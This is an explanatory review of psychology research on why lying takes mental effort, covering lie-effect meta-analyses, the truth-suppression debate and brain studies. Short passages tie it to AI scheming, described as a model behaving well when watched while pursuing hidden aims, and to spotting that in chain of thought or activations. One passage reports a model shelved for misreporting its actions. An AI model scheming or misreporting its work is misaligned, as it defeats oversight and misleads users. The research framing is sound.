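# The mental effort of human deception and what it suggests about AI scheming

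## Why is lying thought to take effort, and what has that to do with AI?

Lying means saying something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Psychologists have traditionally held that this takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and they have spent decades trying to measure and explain the difference. The question also matters to people who work on AI safety, who worry that an AI system could hide its aims from its developers. If hiding them takes effort, that effort might limit the system or make the deception easier to detect.

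Take a man whose wife asks where he was last night. He was with a friend of hers, and he answers that he was working late. An honest husband would recall the evening and describe it. This one has more to do:

1. He retrieves the truth, since he cannot steer around it without knowing what it is.
2. He decides to lie.
3. He builds an alternative that fits what his wife already knows or could find out.
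4. He holds back the true answer while he gives the false one.
5. He remembers what he said, because she may ask again next week.
6. He watches his own face and voice for slips, and watches her for signs of doubt.

*An empirical test of the decision to lie component* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) includes most of this list, which comes from earlier work on lie detection. The honest husband retrieves the truth too, so that step adds effort only because the liar has to keep the truth in mind while saying something else.

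Some evidence supports this list. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues point out that people report finding lies harder than truths, and that brain scans show more activity during lying in frontal regions that complex tasks also engage. No region is consistently more active when people tell the truth. Interviewers can make the difference easier to see by making the task harder for everyone. For example, asking for a story in reverse order hampers liars more than truth-tellers.

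### A theory of the steps

Masip and colleagues complain that a list of reasons, without a mechanism, gives no way to work out when lying would take little effort or when telling the truth would be harder. The most elaborate attempt to supply a mechanism is the Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory, which Walczyk, Harris and colleagues (2014) proposed in *A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies*. It covers lies told in answer to a question when honesty would lose the speaker something important, and it divides the work of lying into the four components in its name. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018) review what makes each component harder or easier in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*.

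Activation brings the truth to mind from long-term memory. A question usually triggers it automatically and with little effort. It takes more effort if the memory is old or the person has to work out the answer, but then an honest answer takes the same effort.

In the decision component, the person weighs lying against honesty. Walczyk and colleagues write the expected value of either option as EV = Σ pᵢvᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of an outcome and vᵢ is how good or bad it would be. The motivation to lie is then M = EV(lying) − EV(truth). Their example, which Masip and colleagues work through, is similar to that of the husband above. A man thinks that if he confesses to an affair, there is a 0.9 chance of divorce, which he rates at −5 on a scale from −5 to 5, and a 0.1 chance that the marriage survives with less trust, which he rates at −1. Confession therefore has an expected value of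 −4.6. If he denies the affair, he sees a 0.8 chance of getting away with it, which he rates at 3 because guilt will spoil some of his happiness, and a 0.2 chance of discovery and divorce, again rated at −5. Denial has an expected value of 1.4, so M is 6 and he lies. Walczyk and colleagues claim only that people choose as if they used such a formula. The decision takes more effort when the question comes as a surprise, because the person has to make it on the spot.

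Masip and colleagues tested this part by asking 75 Spanish criminology students whether they would lie in each of ten imagined situations, then having them rate the likelihood and value of the consequences. M was related to the choice to lie, but when the researchers examined its two halves separately, only the expected consequences of telling the truth were related to the choice. The students seem to have been avoiding the bad consequences of telling the truth without thinking much about whether the lie would work. If people do the same outside the classroom, deciding to lie may take less effort than the formula suggests. However, the students rated the consequences after choosing, so some ratings may be justifications.

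Constructing the lie is the step that varies most in effort. A flat denial or an omission takes almost none, while a wholly invented alibi takes the most. Walczyk and colleagues add a "plausibility principle", an order in which liars look for material. They first try to alter the truth or borrow another real memory, as the husband can if he did work late the Tuesday before. If they have no such memory, they fall back on general knowledge of how such an evening goes, and if they lack that too, they assemble the lie from whatever comes to mind. Each step down this order takes more effort and tends to produce a less believable lie.

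Action is the delivery, in which the liar tries to look sincere. This is harder in an unfamiliar or complicated setting, or when the liar fears being caught. A truth the liar has told many times is also harder to hold back than one they have rarely told.

Theory of mind, the capacity to infer what other people think, plays a part in all four components. The husband needs to know what he wants his wife to believe and also what she would expect to see in an innocent man, which is more demanding. Motivation affects the decision to lie and then how much effort the liar puts into constructing and delivering the lie. Rehearsal reduces the effort. According to *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, which extends an earlier version of the theory, once a person has practised a lie, deciding to lie becomes remembering to lie, and constructing the lie becomes recalling it. In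 their 2018 review, Walczyk and colleagues even allow that a well-rehearsed lie can take less effort than the truth.

Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, tried to separate deciding to lie from constructing the lie by using a very simple task. Participants saw a coloured square and either named its colour or named a different one. Lying added more time when there were two or three false colours to choose from than when there was only one, as one would expect if constructing a lie takes time of its own. Contrary to what the theory would suggest about deciding, the gap between lies and truths was smaller when participants chose for themselves whether to lie than when the computer instructed them. Deciding may still take time, because in the first of these experiments participants pressed a key to register their choice before the square appeared, so most of the time they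 spent deciding wasn't measured.

### Executive functions and the subtraction of reaction times

Psychologists usually explain the effort of lying in terms of executive functions, the general-purpose abilities with which people control their own thinking. Three come up repeatedly in this literature. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once, and a liar uses it to keep track of the truth, the lie and what they know the listener knows. Response inhibition is holding back the first or strongest response that comes to mind, which is often the true answer when someone has just heard a question. Task switching is moving attention from one task to another, which takes effort each time a person goes from honest answers to false ones and back. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* adds that switching can happen within a single lie, because a plausible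 lie contains a good deal of truth. Researchers use "cognitive load" to mean the demand these processes place on a person's limited attention and working memory.

Experimenters can't see any of this directly, so they measure reaction times. The method goes back to Franciscus Donders, a nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist. If two tasks are alike except that one needs an additional mental step, the difference between their reaction times estimates how long that step takes. If a person needs, say, 900 milliseconds to answer yes/no questions truthfully and 1,000 to answer them falsely, lying has added 100 milliseconds. This extra time, or the extra errors that come with it, is called the lie effect. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies of the effect and found it to be large.

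Suchotzki and colleagues say that good measurements of this sort require a computer to time the answers, participants who can answer at once and try to be quick, and an average over at least 20 or so answers of each kind. Using a stopwatch in an ordinary interview does not meet these requirements.

The subtraction also has limits that better timing cannot fix. It works only if lying adds steps without changing those it shares with telling the truth, which may not be true. It also gives a single number for the whole difference between the two conditions, so the extra 100 milliseconds could have come from holding back the truth, picking a lie or switching between the two. Sometimes the extra time may not come from lying at all. In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect several objects, including the real murder weapon, and the suspect denies recognising any of them. Guilty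 people are slower to deny the real one. But Williams and colleagues note that critics have argued that such a test detects hidden knowledge rather than deception itself.

### Lies, secrets, false fronts and scheming

The husband's answer is a single lie that takes a few seconds. He also has a secret, which is information a person means to keep from someone else. A person can keep a secret without lying, as he does every evening that his wife asks nothing.

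A false front is a pattern of words and behaviour that a person keeps up for weeks or years so that others go on believing something untrue. One example is malingering, which means faking illness for gain. A prisoner who pretends to be psychotic has to learn how psychotic people behave, guess what the psychiatrist expects to see, and act accordingly at every meeting. Walczyk and colleagues suspect that this is more complex than inventing an alibi. Malingerers often overdo it, feigning symptoms that are rarer or more extreme than those of real patients. Reaction-time experiments measure single lies, so it is unclear how far their results apply to secrets and fronts.

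In AI safety, scheming means that an AI system behaves well in training or testing so that it can later, or when unobserved, pursue aims its developers would reject. This is closer to keeping up a false front than to telling a single lie. A scheming system could do honest, useful work nearly all the time and need to lie only when someone asked about its aims.

### How a language model produces text

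The AI systems in question are mostly language models, programs that continue a text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token of the text so far as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does arithmetic that revises the numbers using information from earlier tokens. Researchers can record these intermediate numbers, which are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one.

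A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In a standard model, every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. A difficult question gets more computation mainly when the model writes more tokens about it. For that reason, developers now train many models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model can draw on this text in later passes, much as a person uses scratch paper. Much of the computation still happens inside the layers and never appears in the text.

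Developers set the model's internal parameters by training, not by writing rules into the layers by hand. They first adjust the parameters until the model predicts a very large body of text well, then adjust them further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

### The analogy

Deception by such systems is already a practical concern. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. One reason, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, was that the model did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. Such misreporting is not necessarily scheming, which requires a hidden aim.

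Deceiving others takes a person time, attention and memory. The simplest analogy with AI is that a scheming model would also have to do extra work that an equally capable honest model would not. If so, training that favours good results from little computation might remove the scheming. Or the extra work might leave traces in the chain of thought or the activations that an observer could detect, just as a wife might notice that her husband took rather long to answer an easy question.

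## How much slower and less accurate are people when they lie?

In computer tasks, people take about a tenth of a second longer to lie than to tell the truth, and they make more mistakes. The size of the difference depends a lot on the task, partly because researchers have counted different things as lies.

### Four ways to time a lie

Researchers most often use a task called the Sheffield lie test, in which participants answer truthfully when a question appears in yellow and falsely when it appears in blue. For example, a participant called Twan sees "Is your name Twan?" in blue and presses the "no" key as fast as he can, while the computer records how long he takes. Later the same question appears in yellow and he presses "yes". After many such trials, the experimenter subtracts his average time on the yellow questions from his average time on the blue ones. Because Twan answers every question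 both truthfully and falsely, the difference can't come from some questions being longer or harder than others.

The Differentiation of Deception paradigm lacks this safeguard. Twan lies in response to one set of questions and tells the truth in response to another, for instance lying about his name but not his birthday. In one version, participants study a list of words and then say whether each word they see is old or new, giving false answers for some of them. The experimenter has to match the two sets carefully, since a difference in difficulty would look like an effect of lying.

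In the Concealed Information Test, people lie by denying that they recognise something. For example, a participant named Twan might be hiding his identity. First names appear one at a time, and he must press "yes" for a name he learned just before the test, such as Ramses, and "no" for all the others. His "no" to Michael or Luka is true, but his "no" to Twan is a lie. Without the "yes" name, he could press "no" every time without reading the names. The experimenter leaves out the "yes" answers and compares his "no" to Twan with his "no" to the irrelevant names.

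The autobiographical Implicit Association Test is the furthest from ordinary lying, because the suspect never makes a false claim about his past. He only sorts sentences with two keys. Some sentences are obviously true or false at that moment, such as "I am doing a test on a computer." Others describe two versions of his past, in which he either robbed a bank or went to the cinema. In one block of trials, he uses one key for true sentences and sentences about the robbery, and the other key for false sentences and sentences about the cinema. In another block, the robbery shares a key with false sentences and the cinema shares a key with true ones. If he did rob the bank, that block counts as deceptive, and he should be slower in it.

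### The size of the delay

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants, all of whom both lied and told the truth. In the 90 studies that supplied average times, lying took 115 milliseconds longer than telling the truth.

| Task | What counts as a lie | Studies | Average delay | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield lie test | A false answer when the cue calls for one | 55 | 180 ms | 1.29 |
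| Differentiation of Deception | A false answer about one set of items | 16 | 106 ms | 1.35 |
| Concealed Information Test | Denying a familiar item | 34 | 49 ms | 1.30 |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | Sorting a true event with false sentences | 9 | 149 ms | 0.82 |

The 149 milliseconds in the last row come from only three studies, so that figure is very uncertain.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across all 114 studies d was 1.26, but this is probably too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. This bias tends to make small studies show larger effects than big ones, and Suchotzki and colleagues found some evidence of that pattern. When they estimated the results of 23 missing studies and added them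 in, d fell to 1.05. In 41 of the studies, reaction time was only a side measure, for instance in a brain-scanning experiment, so researchers had less reason to hold back a weak result. The average d in those studies was 1.06, so the bias looks real but modest.

About 84% of the variance in the studies' results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average of 1.05 is a poor guide to any particular situation. The task explains some of the variation. In the Concealed Information Test, the importance of the hidden item also seems to matter, since d was 1.60 for things like the participant's own name and 0.74 for trivial details. Despite this variation, none of the 114 studies found that people were reliably slower to tell the truth.

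One study did find that people lied faster than they told the truth, by an enormous margin (d = −6.9), but Suchotzki and colleagues excluded it. Participants pressed "yes" on only about one trial in ten, always to tell the truth, and every lie was a "no". People are slow to press a key they rarely use, and this apparently masked any effect of lying. The exclusion seems right by methodologists' usual standards, and the study shows how easily an unrelated feature of a task can outweigh the effort of a simple lie.

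Lying slowed people down less when experimenters encouraged them to succeed. In 23 studies where experimenters urged participants to lie convincingly or to beat the test, d was 1.00, compared with 1.33 in 85 studies that reported no such encouragement. One might expect the opposite, since a liar who badly wants to succeed has more to be nervous about. Perhaps motivated liars concentrate better and so lie faster, or perhaps they deliberately slow down their truthful answers. Motivation may also have little to do with the difference, because the 23 studies included all nine that used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, which has the smallest effect. When Suchotzki and colleagues compared only studies that used the Concealed Information Test, the effect was still smaller with encouragement, but the gap could easily have been due to chance.

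Coaching makes a much bigger difference. In a separate analysis of 17 studies in which experimenters explained how the test worked or taught participants to beat it, the average lie effect was close to zero. People can close the gap by telling the truth more slowly as well as by lying faster, so this result doesn't mean that lying had become easy for them.

### Why a "large" effect can be a short delay

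A d above 0.8 is large by convention, yet 115 milliseconds is less time than it takes to blink. The explanation lies in the standard deviation that the researchers divide by. In these studies each person is compared with himself, so what matters is how much the lie effect varies from one person to the next, and how much people vary in their overall speed drops out. The formula is

d = (M_lie − M_truth) / √(SD_lie² + SD_truth² − 2r × SD_lie × SD_truth)

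where M is an average reaction time, SD is a standard deviation across people, and r is the correlation between people's lie times and their truth times. The correlation is high, because someone who is quick to tell the truth is usually quick to lie as well.

Suppose lying adds 180 milliseconds, as in the Sheffield test, both standard deviations are 300 milliseconds, and r is 0.88. The denominator of d is then √(90,000 + 90,000 − 158,400), or about 147 milliseconds, so d is 180/147, or about 1.2. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation of 300 milliseconds instead gives a d of only 0.6.

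Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If the differences follow a bell curve, a paired d of 1.2 means that nearly nine in ten people are slower on average when they lie. The 0.6 compares one person's average time for lies with another person's average time for truths, and the liar is slower only about two times in three. An observer who doesn't know how fast someone normally answers can make only this second comparison.

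The same is true in the table, where the delay in the Sheffield test is more than three times as long as in the Concealed Information Test, but d is almost identical because the shorter delay also varies less between people. So d measures how consistent the delay is and is a poor guide to how much extra work a lie involves. It is also sensitive to the correlation, which many studies didn't report. For most tasks, Suchotzki and colleagues filled the gap with 0.88, the average of the 33 studies for which they had it. If the true figure in the example were 0.7, d would drop to about 0.8 even if the delay stayed the same.

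### Errors and switching

People answer more slowly and make more mistakes when they lie, so the delay isn't simply a result of taking more care. *Cortical oscillations and event-related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*, a 2024 experiment, found both effects in almost all of its 44 participants, and the gap between lying and telling the truth did not change over the session. *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty* (2022) reports a paired d of 1.38 for time and 1.30 for errors in a group of 64, so the two effects were about equally consistent. When there are only two keys, a participant who presses the wrong one on a lie trial has told the truth by mistake.

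In the same experiment, participants responded to a tone after each answer. They were slower to respond if they had just been dishonest (d = 0.44), though no less accurate. The researchers suggest that people keep checking a dishonest response after making it. If so, the usual measurements, which stop at the key press, underestimate the effort of dishonesty. But the researchers chose the conditions most likely to reveal this effect, so it may be weaker elsewhere.

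Switching between lying and telling the truth doesn't explain the lie effect in tasks with equal numbers of switches in each direction. Most of these tasks mix lies and truths in random order, and participants are slower and make more errors when they change from one to the other. *Lie, truth, lie* (2015) measured this in two experiments, one with questions about things participants had done in the laboratory and one with neutral facts about their lives. Within the precision of the experiments, switching from truth to lie added as much time and as many errors as switching from lie to truth. Equal numbers of switches in each direction therefore raise the averages for lies and truths equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

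Even so, a liar outside the laboratory whose story is mostly true still has to switch between truth and lies, which takes effort that an honest person telling the same story avoids. The laboratory comparison doesn't measure this extra effort, because its truthful answers also come from someone who is lying half the time.

### Adding mental load

The simplest explanation for why lying is slow is that people have a fixed supply of attention and working memory, and lying uses more of it than telling the truth does. If an experimenter makes people remember a string of letters while they answer, they have less of that supply left. This should impair lying more than telling the truth, so the lie effect should grow.

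*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies with 792 participants to test whether mental load increases the lie effect, the extra time people take to lie. Twelve studies imposed the load with a second task. The rest used time pressure, stress, lack of sleep, questions in a foreign language, or a tiring exercise beforehand. Without the load, truths took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies took 1,205. With it, truths took 1,054 and lies took 1,201. The lie effect shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147, almost entirely because truths were slower. Only two of the 21 studies found that load significantly increased the effect, while eight found that load reduced it.

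This fits poorly with the fixed-supply account, which predicts that the harder task will suffer first. Verschuere and colleagues suggest, while admitting that they are speculating, that load works like a traffic jam, where a fast car loses its advantage over a slow one. The truth is normally quick because it comes to mind easily, and load may take that advantage away.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a liar retrieves the truth before doing anything else. If load delays the retrieval, it should delay the lie by the same amount, but the lies in these studies were no slower. Perhaps people do some of the steps of lying in parallel, so a short delay in one step doesn't change the total time.

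These results don't rule out limited capacity altogether. Some of the loads may have been too weak or may not have worked at all, since other researchers have seriously challenged the claim that a tiring exercise reduces self-control afterwards. Participants might also have kept up their speed at lying by neglecting the second task, in which case they would have forgotten more letters. And pressing "no" instead of "yes" may need so little working memory that remembering a few letters doesn't interfere, whereas inventing an alibi might need more. The evidence that load shrinks the difference between lying and truth-telling times is also weaker than the averages suggest. The shrinkage was clearest in the three studies that used a foreign language, which makes the question harder to read as well as the answer harder to give. In the twelve studies with a second task, it was small enough to be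 due to chance. The safest conclusion is that load does not reliably make lies slower relative to truths, at least when the lies are this simple.

In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, Brennan and Hutchison (2025) tested lies that need slightly more invention. In their first experiment, 75 students answered questions such as "What is your dream car?" aloud in a word or two, after a cue told them whether to lie. As they did this, they had to remember the positions of either four dots in a straight line or six dots scattered over a grid. Lies took longer to begin than truths, both in this experiment and in a second one. The memory task had different effects in the two experiments, and the researchers doubted whether it had worked as intended.

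### Do instructed lies resemble real ones?

Twan believes his answer to the blue question is false, but he isn't trying to make anyone believe it, so strictly speaking he isn't lying. The experimenter told him to give that answer, and the only audience is a computer. He also has no decision to make and nothing to lose. An effect that appears only under these conditions would be of little interest outside the laboratory.

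Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, got closer to real dishonesty by tempting students to cheat. The students took an online quiz at home and could earn extra course credit if they got all ten questions right. Eight questions were easy, but hardly anyone could answer the other two without looking them up, such as who coined the word "dinosaur". The researchers told some students to cheat. The others merely had the opportunity, and 175 of them answered both hard questions correctly, while 62 answered neither. Then came a surprise Concealed Information Test in which the quiz answers were the items to hide. (One of the hard questions was originally about the author of a memoir by Carrie Fisher. She died halfway through the study, and the researchers had to discard 44 students who might have got her name from the news.)

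Both the 107 instructed cheaters and the 142 voluntary cheaters with usable results were slower to deny the answers they had looked up, so the effect doesn't depend on people being told to cheat. But in the reaction-time test, the researchers told everyone to conceal what they knew, so even the voluntary cheaters were lying on instruction.

Lies may take longer than truths when people choose whether to lie. In *An EEG Dataset of Neural Signatures in a Competitive Two-Player Game*, 23 people played against an opponent, sometimes choosing whether to lie and sometimes following an instruction. Chosen lies took 552 milliseconds and chosen truths took 502. When players followed instructions, lies took 521 milliseconds and truths took 513, a difference that could be due to chance. The time needed to make a choice can't be the whole explanation, because chosen truths also involved a choice and were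 the fastest responses. Players may have been honest unless they decided to lie. But they also chose when to lie, and they may have been thinking harder at those moments anyway.

In Williams and colleagues' experiments with coloured squares, by contrast, the gap was smaller when participants chose for themselves whether to lie. There were few players and the tasks had little in common, so we can't conclude that free choice generally widens or narrows the gap.

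In other experiments, the lies are entirely the participant's own idea, but researchers cannot time them. In the die-under-cup task, a participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. The experimenter never knows who lied, only that a group reported more high numbers than a fair die would produce. *Honesty requires time* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2013) defends against criticism experiments in which people reported higher numbers when they had to answer quickly. It concludes that cheating is the automatic response when it pays and nobody is watching, and that people need time to be honest.

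Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, suspected that the participants in those experiments had made up their lies before the time pressure began. In their own experiment, people rolled an eight-sided die and reported the results either immediately or after a delay. Reports were higher after the delay, which suggests that lying needed time, but the difference appeared only in the first half of the experiment. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) reports three experiments in which people memorised letters while rolling dice, and likewise concludes that occupying people's minds makes them more honest. Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, describe the overall evidence as mixed.

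If Shalvi and colleagues are right, the lie effect could still hold, because dice experiments measure how often people lie, while reaction-time tasks measure how long a lie takes once the person is going to tell it. Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that temptation may make it easier to decide to lie without making the lie itself easier to produce. To test that properly, an experimenter would need to time individual lies that people told freely, for money, to someone they hoped would believe them.

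## Does a liar have to suppress the truth first?

The true answer to an easy question usually comes to mind without effort. Most theories of lying, including Walczyk and colleagues' Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory, assume that this happens to liars too. On this view, when Twan has to deny that his name is Twan, he thinks of "yes" first and holds it back while he presses "no". This idea, known as the truth default, is the most popular explanation of why lies take longer than truths.

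The idea that a liar has to suppress the truth first combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the true answer becomes active in the liar's mind before the false one. The second is that the liar then has to inhibit the true answer, which takes effort. The first could be true without the second, because the true answer might fade by itself, or the liar might use it.

### Signs that the truth comes first

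The evidence for the first claim is good, and some of it comes from measuring people's movements and muscle activity. Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere describe three such experiments in *Lying relies on the truth*. In one, people answered questions by moving a Wii remote towards a "yes" or "no" on a large screen, and when they lied, their arms veered towards the true answer. In another, people used one arm to say that a word was old and the other to say that it was new. When they lied, the muscles of the arm for the true answer more often became active before the other arm moved. In the third, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement. These pulses make a finger twitch, and the twitch is stronger if the person is already preparing to move that finger. While people prepared to lie about whether they knew a face, the twitch became larger in the digit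 that would have given the honest answer.

Debey and colleagues suspected that liars also use the truth to make the lie. In an earlier survey, 76% of people said they lied in answer to yes/no questions by saying the opposite of the truth. But people are often wrong about how their own minds work, so the researchers looked for evidence in reaction times.

Twenty-six students took a Sheffield lie test in which the word "YES" or "NO" appeared above and below the key word of each question, with instructions to ignore it. Suppose Twan, a student, is asked whether he is a student, and the colour is the cue to lie. He has to press "no". If the truth only interferes with his lie, seeing "NO" should help him, because that is the answer he needs. If he first retrieves the truth and then reverses it, seeing "YES" should help him, because it makes the truth easier to retrieve.

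Students lied faster and more accurately when the screen showed the true answer than when it showed the false one, even though the false answer was the word they had to choose. Lies took 1,289 milliseconds on average with the true answer on screen and 1,311 with the false one, and the error rates were 11.2% and 15.6%. In a second experiment, with 49 students, the size of the effect depended on how often the extra word was true. Students who saw the true answer on three-quarters of trials, and so had a reason to attend to it, lied 71 milliseconds faster with the true answer than with the false one. For those who saw it on only a quarter of trials, the difference was 11 milliseconds and could easily have been due to chance.

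One result from the first experiment fits less well. Students lied fastest (1,263 milliseconds) when meaningless symbols replaced the words, so the true answer helped only in comparison with the false one. Debey and colleagues reply that symbols are a poor baseline because they are easier to ignore than words. A more serious limitation is that a yes/no question has only one possible lie, which is always the reverse of the truth. The husband who claims he was working late can't produce that answer by reversing the truth, though he still needs the truth to know what to avoid.

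If lying consists of retrieving the truth and then changing it, lies will take longer even if the liar never has to suppress the truth. The lie effect alone is therefore not evidence of inhibition.

### Delta plots

Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, looked for signs of inhibition by comparing people's fast and slow answers. In most reaction-time tasks, the gap between a harder and an easier condition grows as responses get slower. Inhibition should counteract this growth because it takes time to build up and so helps much more with slow answers than with quick ones.

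Psychologists have found this pattern in the Simon task, where people press a left key for red and a right key for green. If a red shape appears on the right of the screen, people are tempted to press the key on that side, and they take longer to press the correct one. But the delay stops growing, and often shrinks, among their slowest responses, apparently because they have had time to suppress the temptation. If liars suppress the truth in the same way, the lie effect should also level off.

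A delta plot is a graph that shows whether it does. To make one:

1. Sort a person's truthful answers from fastest to slowest and divide them into four equal groups. Do the same with the lies.
2. Subtract the average time of the fastest quarter of truths from that of the fastest quarter of lies, then repeat this for the other three quarters. This gives four lie effects.
3. Plot each lie effect against the average response time in its quarter.
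4. Calculate the slope between neighbouring points, which is the change in the lie effect divided by the change in response time.

For example, in one group the lie effect rose from 202 to 274 milliseconds between the first and second quarters, while the average response time rose from 1,090 to 1,413. The slope is 72/323, or about 0.22. A slope of zero means the lie effect has levelled off, and a negative slope means it is shrinking.

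Debey and colleagues ran two experiments with the Sheffield lie test and analysed data from 54 students in the first and 34 in the second. They expected people who are good at inhibition to have small lie effects, so they split each group at the median into students with small effects and students with large ones.

| Lie effect (ms) | Fastest quarter | Second | Third | Slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
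| Experiment 1, small-effect half | 69 | 86 | 77 | 90 |
| Experiment 1, large-effect half | 202 | 274 | 341 | 446 |
| Experiment 2, small-effect half | 68 | 84 | 45 | −86 |
| Experiment 2, large-effect half | 136 | 218 | 294 | 363 |

The lie effect levelled off only among students whose lie effects were small to begin with. In the second experiment it reversed, so that their slowest lies were faster than their slowest truths. Debey and colleagues argue that the truth must therefore be actively suppressed, because if it merely faded, the lie effect could shrink to zero but not reverse. However, the reversal narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

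An anonymous reviewer also pointed out a problem with how they formed the groups. They sorted the students by the lie effect and then examined the same effect within each group. A student's overall lie effect is roughly the average of the four quarters, and the slowest quarter influences that average most because it varies most from person to person. Choosing students with a small average therefore tends to select those with a small effect in the slowest quarter, so the plot will flatten even if nobody is inhibiting anything. Debey and colleagues found similar patterns when they simulated data without inhibition, and they accept that a statistical artefact is plausible.

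One way round the problem is to recombine the two halves. They are equal in size, so averaging each pair of rows in the table gives the result for everyone. In the first experiment, the combined lie effect rises steadily, from 136 milliseconds to 180, 209 and 268. In the second, it goes from 102 to 151, 170 and 139. Only the second experiment now shows any levelling off, and that depends on the slowest quarter, where individual results varied enormously.

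As another remedy, Debey and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the reaction times. The slopes were negative in both halves, which they take as further evidence of inhibition. But taking logarithms turns absolute differences into proportional ones. In the large-effect half of the first experiment, lies took about 20% longer than truths in every quarter, so the result would look much the same if lying simply lengthened every response by a fifth. A better test, which they suggest, would be to sort people by performance on a separate inhibition task before looking at their lies.

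### What is left when the lie needs no invention

Williams and colleagues came close to isolating suppression by asking participants to lie or tell the truth about the colour of a square. In the simplest version, the square was either red or blue and the computer told participants whether to lie, so they had no decision to make and only one possible lie. Lies still took 64 milliseconds longer than truths in one experiment and 94 in another. Williams and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants needed time to suppress the true colour.

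In a later experiment, adding a third colour raised the lie effect from 53 to 129 milliseconds, so choosing between two lies accounted for more than half of the longer delay. The remaining 53 milliseconds are best read as an upper limit on suppression time, since they would also include the step from "red" to "blue" that Debey and colleagues describe.

When participants chose for themselves whether to lie, the gap narrowed mainly because truths became slower. In the second experiment, choosing added 39 milliseconds to the truth and almost nothing to lies. In both experiments, participants also named the wrong colour more often after choosing to tell the truth than after choosing to lie (7.9% of the time against 2.0% in the first). If the truth were always the stronger response, we would expect most slips to come after choosing to lie. Williams and colleagues suggest that anyone who has considered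 both answers must suppress the one they reject, even when that answer is the lie.

### Brain scans

The first researchers to scan people's brains while they lied were looking for signs that liars hold back the truth. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that Spence and colleagues (2001) had people answer yes/no questions in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They predicted that holding back the truth would engage the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and that generating the lie would engage an upper part. As predicted, lying increased activity in the lower part, on both sides of the brain. Activity also increased in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with detecting conflict between responses, and in some areas further back.

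A region that is active during inhibition may have other functions, so its activity during lying doesn't prove that the liar is inhibiting anything. *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception* (Christ, Van Essen and colleagues, 2009) pooled the locations where earlier studies had found more activity for lies than for truths, and compared them with pooled locations from studies of working memory, inhibition and task switching. Ten of the 13 deception regions overlapped with at least one of these functions. But the upper prefrontal and rear parietal regions overlapped only with working memory, and the lower prefrontal region that Spence and colleagues had linked to inhibition overlapped with more than one function. Christ and colleagues concluded that working memory was particularly important. That finding fits a liar who keeps the truth in mind to work from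 it at least as well as one who tries to suppress it.

Meier and colleagues later pooled 45 studies and found seven regions that were consistently more active during deception. These included the insula but not the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus, which is the part of the lower prefrontal cortex most closely tied to inhibition and had appeared in earlier reviews. They instead emphasise the supramarginal gyrus, towards the back of the brain, which they connect with the social side of deception. Christ and colleagues had found that deception regions in the same area matched none of their three functions.

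Some better evidence links lying with inhibition. *Neural processes underlying self- and other-related lies* (2009) looked at differences between individuals and found that lying involved a network that limits people's performance on interference tasks, in which they have to ignore a misleading signal. This was true whether people lied about themselves or about someone else. But resolving a conflict between two answers doesn't necessarily mean suppressing one of them.

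### Disrupting the brain

Researchers can test whether a brain region is necessary for lying by disrupting it. If the right inferior frontal gyrus suppresses the truthful answer, disrupting it should make people slower to lie or more likely to blurt out the truth. Verschuere, Schuhmann and Sack tested this prediction of the inhibition account directly in 2012, using a burst of magnetic pulses that temporarily disturbs activity in the region. Debey and colleagues report that, contrary to the prediction, the pulses did not impair people's performance in a reaction-time lie test. The stimulation may have been too weak, or other regions may have compensated.

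Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, targeted the same area with a weak electric current. They analysed results from 113 students who judged general-knowledge statements, lying or telling the truth as instructed, while trying to remember the last word of each statement. One form of stimulation on the right side made students less likely to follow the instruction to tell the truth, as long as the memory task was within their capacity. Lying was less affected. This could be a fluke, because each of the five groups had only 21 to 24 students, and a review the paper cites of four earlier deception studies found that the average effect of electrical stimulation was close to zero (d = −0.06).

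Stimulating a different region has had a more positive result. *Functional Connectivity Pattern Analysis Underlying Neural Oscillation Synchronization during Deception* mentions an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the upper prefrontal cortex weakened the P300, a brain-wave marker of deception. But the P300 also appears when people recognise something important to them, so a weaker P300 doesn't show that they found it harder to lie.

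### Do the scans show deception at all?

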